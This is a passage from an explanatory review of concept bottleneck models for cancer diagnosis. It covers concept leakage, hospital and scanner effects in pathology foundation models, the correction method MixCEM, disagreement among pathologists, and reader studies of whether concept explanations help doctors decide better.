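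Large weights can make training unstable because a few images count for so much. Enouen and Galhotra therefore also alter some of the overrepresented images. In their bird example, they combine a photograph of a waterbird on water with an image of bamboo to make the background a less reliable clue. They then retrain the encoder and the head on the weighted and altered images.

On test sets with known shortcuts, the method improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model. In the skin example, that group might be melanomas without a ruler. The method removes the reward for using the unwanted concept but does not restrict what the scores can contain, so a grade or colour score could still reveal that a ruler is present. The method also depends on the expert noticing the problem. In the biopsy example, nobody could mark the trace of metastasis for removal,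 because it has no name and no score of its own.

### A procedure for choosing a design

Parisini and colleagues recommend comparing several heads on the true concept values, the test described earlier, before training any image encoder. In the biopsy example, even the most flexible head reaches only 75% accuracy, so a concept is missing. A black box that correctly judged whether the cancer had spread for 80% of low-grade patients would reach 90% accuracy overall, which would confirm that the image contains information the concept set lacks.

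The remedy is to add staging data. If a scan shows whether the cancer has spread, the developers can enter metastasis as a second concept, and even a linear head then predicts correctly for every patient. This is better than the black box because the scan provides information that the biopsy image only weakly indicates. The radiologist can also check the metastasis value, which isn't possible when traces of it are hidden in the grade score. The value should therefore come from the scan, not from a second score that the encoder guesses from the biopsy.

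Next, the developers choose how to pass on each concept. Grade and metastasis are yes-or-no findings here, so rounded values or probabilities suit them better than log-odds. If the developers use rounded values and independent training, they don't need to choose λ. If they train the model jointly instead, they should use CTL and ICL to find a λ that keeps leakage low while the model still performs the task well.

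These leakage scores are still necessary after the scan has made the concept set complete. The prediction head no longer needs the information about metastasis in the grade score, but an encoder trained on biopsy images may leave it there. Because metastasis is now a named concept, the ICL can detect this as interconcept leakage. If undetected, the information would remain in the grade score even after a radiologist corrected the metastasis concept.

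If the concept set stays incomplete, Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model, while Espinosa Zarlenga would accept controlled leakage. In the biopsy example, a hospital without access to scans could still use the model for high-grade patients, because true grade alone settles the decision for them, and refer everyone with a low-grade tumour elsewhere for staging. For predicting drug response from a slide, patients cannot be divided this way if nobody knows which concept is missing, so the advice against a concept-based model is harder to reject.

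## Changes of hospital, scanner and annotator

A hospital that accepts some leakage relies on the leaked signal meaning the same thing on its slides as on the training slides. In the biopsy example, the head recommends therapy for any grade score above 0.1. Suppose the model is used at a hospital whose darker or paler stain raises or lowers the log-odds of every score by 1.

| Grade | Metastasis | Original score | Darker stain | Paler stain |
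|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Low | Yes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| High | No | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| High | Yes | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

With the darker stain, the model recommends therapy for every patient, including the quarter who do not need it. With the paler stain, it misses every low-grade patient with metastases. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% in both cases, but every score stays on the correct side of 0.5, so a pathologist finds no grade to correct. The AUC at the new hospital is still 1 because the shift does not change the patients' ranking. Some grades would become visibly wrong only if the shift exceeded about 1.39. A model that rounds its scores would not be affected by the smaller shift.

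The leaked signal may also have come from the hospital. Suppose 80% of low-grade patients at a referral centre have metastases, compared with 20% at a community hospital, and the two laboratories stain their slides differently. A head that uses only the stain is right about metastasis for 80% of these patients. At a third hospital, which stains like the referral centre but has patients like those at the community hospital, the same head is right for 20%. A high CTL on data from the first two hospitals would indicate that the grade score contains extra information, but not whether that information came from the tissue or the stain.

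### Recognising the hospital from the slide

Neural networks easily recognise where a slide came from. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* covers more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. Networks could identify the hospital that submitted a slide even after the researchers had standardised the colours. Survival, mutations and tumour stage also differed between hospitals, which biased the measured accuracy of models that predict them. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from a network trained to classify cancers on TCGA.

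Pathology foundation models, which supply the embeddings for many concept models, have the same problem. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on tiles from five cancer types and five centres. A simple classifier on the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. They also calculated a robustness index from the 50 nearest neighbours of each tile:

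R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had 0.74.

The newest replication with comparable figures is *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, July 2026), which tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 tiles from Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. A majority vote among each tile's nearest neighbours identified its centre with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.91 to 1.00. A control model trained on ordinary photographs reached 0.91, so the centre can be identified without training on medical images.

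For every tile, they also compared the distance to tiles with the same diagnosis (tumour or normal) from other centres and the distance to tiles with the opposite diagnosis from the same centre. The last column gives the share of tiles for which those with the opposite diagnosis from the same centre were at least as close.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, tumour or normal | Balanced accuracy, centre | Tiles where the centre dominates |
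|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 99.3% |

The four models recognise tumours about equally well but differ greatly in how much the hospital affects their embeddings. A developer who compared only their diagnostic accuracy would miss this difference.

A model can recognise the hospital without using it to make predictions. De Jong and colleagues found signs that models do use it in the errors of nearest-neighbour classifiers. For Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from the same centre as the misclassified tile in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

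In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whole-slide classifiers on four tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two hospitals. They varied how strongly diagnosis was correlated with hospital in the training slides, from no correlation to each diagnosis coming from only one of the two hospitals. The test slides had no such correlation. Accuracy fell as the correlation in the training slides grew stronger, which means the classifiers had learned to use the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

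The size of the effect depended on the model and the task. At distinguishing the two types of breast cancer, CONCH had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, averaged over all strengths of the link, and KAIKO had 61.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Part of this gap may reflect KAIKO's lower accuracy even without a link. The hospital had the least effect on the embeddings of CONCH and KEEP, the two image-language models in the test. This is mildly encouraging for concept scores based on text, but KEEP averaged only 54.8% at detecting lymph node metastases with the same pooling method.

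### Correcting the images or the embeddings

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a statistical method that estimates each hospital's typical shift and spread in the embeddings and removes them. It lowered the average score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, pooling method and task. When diagnosis and hospital are closely linked, removing the difference between hospitals can also remove part of the difference between diagnoses. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models and found that standardising the stain and correcting the embeddings together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

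Scanner effects may be easier to correct when researchers have scans of the same tissue from several devices. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses tissue stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven devices. The embeddings from different scanners were arranged similarly but appeared to be shifted by a nearly constant amount. If a concept score is a weighted sum of the embedding's values, a constant shift adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, as in the stain example. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study with a matching pattern, in which the choice of scanner changed the predictions' calibration but the AUC stayed largely stable.

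Both works retrain the foundation model so that its embeddings depend less on the scanner and the stain. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) adds a similar objective while training a model to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer treatment, and reports better results across scanners without a loss of performance. These methods address technical differences, so they would not help with a leaked signal that depends on the mix of patients, as in the referral centre example.

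### Leakage poisoning

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, showed that correcting a model's concepts often fails to repair its predictions if the model lets extra information reach the head. A doctor at the new hospital may therefore be unable to repair predictions this way. After someone corrects every concept in a standard CBM, the head receives the same values for a distorted image as for a familiar one. In a CEM, the corrections select vectors that still come from the distorted image, so the head continues to receive unfamiliar values, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

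The CEM version of the biopsy example shows how this could affect patients. Suppose a new scanner sets the entry that records metastasis to 1 on every slide, and only 10% of the hospital's low-grade patients have metastases. The model then recommends therapy for everybody, even after a pathologist has confirmed each grade. If half of the tumours are high grade, the model is right in 55% of cases, whereas giving therapy only to high-grade patients would be right in 95%.

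Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections, which they call bounded intervenability. After a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible prediction from the corrected concepts alone, even on unfamiliar images. Their own model, MixCEM, aims to meet this standard and still use leaked information on familiar images. It gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds a part r(x) that depends on the image:

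vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p̂)) · r(x)

H(p̂) is the entropy of the predicted concept probability, in bits. At a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The idea is that unfamiliar images make concept predictions less certain, so less information leaks. Training also includes a loss for predictions made from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone, so that the head can work without the image-dependent part. It also removes that part at random for some concepts.

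The researchers tested MixCEM on photographs of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects. On undistorted images, it was at most 1.4 percentage points less accurate than a CEM. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, both models identified about 74.5% of birds, compared with 56.5% for a standard CBM. They then added random black and white specks to the test images. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, corrections made MixCEM up to about 48% more accurate than a CEM.

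In another experiment, the background of each bird photograph was linked to the species, much as a hospital can be linked to a diagnosis. The background matched the species during training but not in the final test. When the concept set was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a version of the CEM trained to respond better to corrections.

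MixCEM still depends heavily on human corrections. With specks on 5% of the pixels, it identified only 29.7% of birds before any correction, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. It also fell below the minimum standard on the everyday objects and briefly on the faces, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels. If an image is too distorted for an expert to judge a concept, nobody can make the correction.

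None of these tests used medical images, and a change of stain may not make a model less certain. In the example with the paler stain, the score for a low-grade tumour falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and its entropy from 0.29 to 0.14 bits, so MixCEM would keep 86% of the image-dependent part instead of 71%. The model would use more leaked information when that information had become less reliable. MixCEM recalibrates the concept probabilities after training, but a hospital with a different stain might need to repeat this on its own slides.

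### Disagreement among pathologists

Pathologists' judgments of a concept also vary. Studies usually measure their agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives typical kappas for Gleason scoring of 0.4 to 0.5 among general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 among specialists in urological pathology. The study's own pathologists had a kappa of 0.63. In *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, 23 expert pathologists graded the same 87 cases, and fewer than two-thirds of them chose the same grade in 36 of those cases.

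Agreement falls further for the detailed features that a concept model would show. In the GleasonXAI data, Mittmann and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. At least two of the three annotators agreed on a Gleason pattern for 97.5% of tissue pixels, on a feature for 86.4%, and on a more detailed version of the feature for 67.8%. More detailed concepts would give a doctor a fuller explanation but give the model less consistent labels to learn from.

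Kappa can be misleading for rare findings. In *Reliability of whole mount radical prostatectomy histopathology as the ground truth*, two pathologists examined 74 slides and had a kappa of 0.92 for Gleason pattern 4 but 0 for pattern 5. One marked pattern 5 on one slide and the other on two, so the zero is weak evidence of how well they would agree on a larger set.

Disagreement between pathologists limits the concept accuracy a model can achieve. Suppose half of all tumours are high grade and two pathologists each misjudge a random 10%. They agree when both are right (81% of cases) or both are wrong (1%), which gives a kappa of 0.64. An encoder that always recognised the true grade would match either pathologist's labels in only 90% of cases, and the majority vote of three such pathologists in 97%. The Gleason studies use more than two categories, so their kappas do not translate directly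 into these percentages, but a concept accuracy of 90% could reflect errors in the labels as much as errors by the model.

A different concept loss can make training less sensitive to wrong labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tests one after flipping 10% to 40% of the training labels at random. Models trained with it kept more of their accuracy and generally responded better to corrections than models trained with the usual loss. Pathologists' disagreements are rarely random, however, because they concentrate on borderline tumours and may follow local habits.

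Differences in how pathologists grade can make an encoder learn to recognise the hospital, even without a task loss. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of slides, and 20% of the tumours at each are borderline. The first hospital's pathologist calls all of these high grade, and the second's calls them all low grade. An encoder that ignores the hospital can match at most 90% of the labels. One that recognises each hospital's stain can infer which pathologist graded the slide and match every label. Its concept accuracy would look perfect on slides from these two hospitals, but not on slides from a third.

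This counts as leakage if the developers treat the grade that a panel of experts would assign as the true concept, because the encoder's score then contains extra information about the hospital. It doesn't count as leakage if they treat the recorded label as the true concept, since that label already includes the hospital's influence.

Like wrong labels, disagreement among pathologists can cause false alarms. If tumours that pathologists disagree on have an intermediate risk of recurrence, a score of 0.67 that reflects a two-to-one vote predicts recurrence better than the majority label does. Developers could check for this by calculating the CTL with the share of votes as the true concept.

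### Checks before clinical use

The 2026 review of explainable AI in pathology by Innani and colleagues recommends four kinds of validation for CBMs. The first is to compare the predicted concepts with expert annotations, taking into account how much the experts differ. For single cells, where the GleasonXAI annotators had a kappa of 0.15, a low match with one pathologist would be weak evidence of a faulty encoder. The agreement between model and pathologist is more informative when compared with the agreement between two pathologists on the same slides.

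Developers should then check that concepts remain consistent across hospitals and scanners. According to the review, explainability studies rarely do this, and most use test slides from the same institution as the training slides. Keeping whole hospitals out of the training data gives a fairer test, and *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* proposes a method for dividing a collection this way. Rescanning the same glass slides can separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients. In the stain example, developers would have to compare the exact scores, because the yes-or-no grades stay the same.

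The review suggests monitoring leakage by removing concepts or making controlled changes to the input. If removing a concept barely affects a prediction that should depend on it, the head probably gets its information elsewhere. This test would miss the leak in the biopsy example because grade is the head's only input, so removing it makes the prediction fail with or without leakage. Digitally changing the stain but not the tissue would reveal the leak, since the recommendation would change while the grade stayed the same.

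Developers should report the uncertainty of each concept and how it affects the diagnosis. A grade score of 0.12 ± 0.05 is clearly "low grade", but the range includes the 0.1 cut-off for therapy. If the report gave only the grade, this patient's result would look certain, even though a slightly different scan could reverse the recommendation.

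## Whether doctors decide better with concept models

Doctors may trust a concept model more without making better decisions, so studies of its use need to measure several outcomes separately. Decision accuracy is the share of cases a doctor gets right with the model's help. Trust is how much she says she relies on the model, or how often she follows it. Error detection is how often she rejects a wrong prediction, and time is how long each case takes.

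A doctor's accuracy and her ability to catch the model's errors can change in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and seeing its concepts leads a doctor to follow it in another 5% of the cases it gets right and another 5% of those it gets wrong. She gains four correct decisions and loses one, so her accuracy improves even though she catches fewer of the model's errors.

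### Phishing emails and sparrows

The largest of these studies, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), tested CBMs with 705 adults from an online panel rather than with doctors. One group of 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another of 342 sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Each person classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was wrong on two of the ten.

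Each participant received either no support, the model's predicted label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts they could switch on and off. Three concepts pointed to each class. For example, "time pressure" suggested a fraudulent email, and "striped chest" suggested a Savannah sparrow. The odds ratios in the table compare each supported group's odds of a right answer with those of the group without support, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

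| Support | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Sparrows: accuracy | Sparrows: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Label only | 81% | 1.44 (1.11–1.89) | 79% | 1.42 (0.95–2.11) |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 1.75 (1.33–2.31) | 82% | 1.85 (1.24–2.76) |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 (1.25–2.18) | 83% | 1.98 (1.32–2.96) |

People did better with concepts than with no support, but neither version of the concepts was significantly better than the model's label alone in either task. Someone who copied every label would have scored 80%, so people with editable concepts did only about three points better than the model by itself.

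The main evidence that concepts add something to the label comes from the people in the sparrow task who changed at least one concept. Of the 86 people who could edit concepts, 56 did, and their accuracy was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that users have to interact with the concepts to get the full benefit.

However, the people who chose to interact may have been more attentive, and the label-only group had no similar exclusion. The researchers reply that the same exclusion did not improve the email results as much. But the odds ratio for emails also rose, from 1.65 to 2.04, compared with 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows. Self-selection could therefore explain much of the gain.

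In a questionnaire, overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support. In both tasks, people who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the model could outperform a novice. People's confidence in their own answers did not differ between the groups in the email task. In the sparrow task, it was higher with editable concepts than with no support, with medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

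The setting was very different from oncology. The participants were not specialists, a wrong answer harmed nobody, and the researchers chose photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels and 74% of the email labels. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when users are unsure of the answer but can easily recognise the concepts. A pathologist judging whether a patient needs systemic therapy could be in that position, provided the model used findings that pathologists agree on.

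### Dermatologists and melanoma

Reader studies, in which doctors diagnose stored images, resemble cancer care more closely. Most explanation tools for skin cancer highlight parts of the image. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on such tools. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and eight used text with concepts familiar to dermatologists.

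Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested the second kind on 116 clinicians. Their model looks for melanoma features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and the features it had found.

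| Outcome | Prediction only | Prediction and features | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |

Without AI, the clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2%. The prediction added about six points, and the features added less than one more, a gain that could be due to chance. With the features, the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. Some of this increase may have other causes, because the phase that showed the features also showed the model's confidence and always came last.

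The clinicians' trust depended partly on whether the model's reasons matched their own. When a clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, trust correlated at 0.23 with the overlap between the features they chose. When both diagnosed an ordinary mole, the correlation was −0.1. The model's most common reason for that diagnosis was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like melanoma. The dermatologists who labelled the training images knew each diagnosis, and one of them chose this reason for most of the moles. A doctor cannot check this reason independently, because she would already have to know that the mole is harmless.

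In a follow-up study, explanations improved accuracy slightly. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation (p = 0.013). With 16 images, one diagnosis is worth 6.25 points, so the gain is less than half an image per dermatologist.

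Every dermatologist saw the predictions alone first, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. The researchers think it unlikely that the dermatologists remembered the images, but practice could still have contributed to the results. A second group that saw the explanations first would have tested this.

The 2024 model derives the diagnosis from the features, whereas the 2025 model predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs. The gain in accuracy with the 2025 model therefore supports showing doctors named features but is not evidence for a concept bottleneck. The 2025 study also showed only the feature the model was most confident about, while the 2024 study showed all of them. The researchers suspect that the longer list confused people.

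In both studies, doctors using the model's explanations scored lower than the model did alone on its test set. The doctors' balanced accuracy was 73.2% in 2024 and 82.7% in 2025, compared with 81% and 86.5% for the model. The explanations did not let the doctors keep all of the model's correct answers while rejecting its mistakes.

### How many concepts a doctor checks

These studies show that people change few concepts, but none establishes the largest number a doctor can check. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a CBM with 22 concepts. Each doctor diagnosed ten skin photographs and could adjust any concept with a slider.

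Seven of the 12 doctors changed at least one concept. The doctors made changes on about 32 of the 120 images they diagnosed, adjusting an average of 2.5 concepts on each of those images. Nearly half of the changes were to intermediate values or to a concept the doctor had already adjusted, so doctors probably made some of them to see how the model would respond.

The model predicted 91% of concept values correctly on its test data, or about two errors per image. If errors were independent, 87% of images would contain at least one, but the doctors changed something on only 27%. The comparison is rough because the study images may have been easier or harder than the test data. Accuracy did not improve significantly. As Bogani and colleagues point out, the experiment had no group without concepts or without AI, so it cannot separate their effects.

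Even with six clear concepts, people left most detection errors uncorrected. When they could edit the concepts, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected sparrow concepts and 22% of the wrongly detected email concepts. Among those who edited anything, the shares were about a half and a third. They also changed 5% of the correct sparrow concepts and 9% of the correct email concepts.

Time is one likely reason. The dermatologists in the eye-tracking study expected to spend 10 to 12 minutes on 16 images, or about 40 seconds each. If checking one concept took five seconds, checking 22 would take almost two minutes. A concept score for a whole-slide image could take much longer to check, because it summarises thousands of tiles.

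Bogani and colleagues did not measure time. The eye-tracking study measured effort by counting fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. The explanation raised the average number of fixations per image from 14.2 to 16.7 when dermatologists agreed with the model, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. A fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the explanation added roughly one second of looking. That is a short time, but it applies to a single feature and does not include the time needed to correct a list.

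Doctors therefore normally correct only some of a model's concepts, so the harm that Verghese and colleagues found after partial corrections matters in practice. Developers should test a model with the two or three corrections that doctors actually make, including mistaken ones, as well as with every concept set to its true value.

### Trust in a wrong answer

A visible list of concepts could make a wrong prediction more convincing. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians agreed with 63% of the model's wrong predictions when they saw no features and 67.9% when they did. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points, so the study doesn't establish the effect, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one either.

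The sparrow results for fixed concepts were in the same direction. The published averages imply that, on items the model got wrong, people were right roughly 70% of the time without support, 55% with the label alone and 50% with fixed concepts. The difference between fixed concepts and no support was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and the difference between fixed concepts and the label alone could easily be due to chance. With editable concepts, people got 60% right. Furby and colleagues also report that changing concepts often increased people's trust in the model, and that this trust was sometimes misplaced.

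The email task provides the clearest counter-evidence. When the model was wrong, people shown fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). A wrong label probably looked less convincing beside concepts that did not fit the email. The researchers drew the model's errors from only six emails in this task and four photographs in the sparrow task, so both results rest on very few errors.

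Visible errors can also make people reject a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow task, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of accepting a correct label by 0.72 with fixed concepts and by 1.21 with editable ones. Neither effect was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p = 0.042). Being able to correct a concept may help people keep trusting a correct prediction despite the error.

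A doctor can use concepts to catch only the errors that are visible in them. In the earlier stain example, a pathologist would agree with every grade even when the recommended treatment was wrong, and that agreement might make her more willing to accept the recommendation. This is plausible because doctors' trust in melanoma diagnoses made by a model correlated with how much the model's reasons overlapped with their own.

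These studies did not test that possibility, because none compared a model that leaks with one that does not. Bogani and colleagues used independent training, which limits what the task head can learn from leaked information. Their interface showed each concept only as present or absent, while the head used the exact score, so a doctor using such an interface could not see any information that leaked through the exact scores. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the same set of concepts could lead to different labels.

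### Evidence from patient care

All the doctors in these studies diagnosed stored images. In the eye-tracking study, half the lesions were melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists see are harmless. The dermatologists also lacked the patient information they would have in a clinic. Chanda and colleagues call for prospective studies in clinical settings to test whether explanations help more than AI predictions alone.

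*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared the diagnostic accuracy of an AI system with that of dermatologists at several German centres. It did not examine explainability or whether the system changed how dermatologists managed their patients. Neither this study nor the reader studies are prospective trials of a concept model in cancer care.

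A trial could randomly assign doctors to see either the prediction alone or the prediction with editable concepts. Researchers would need to count missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies separately, and record how long each case took and how often doctors followed a wrong prediction. A trial on slides would also need to include pathologists, since how well doctors check one mole does not reliably predict how well they would check a concept score for a whole slide.
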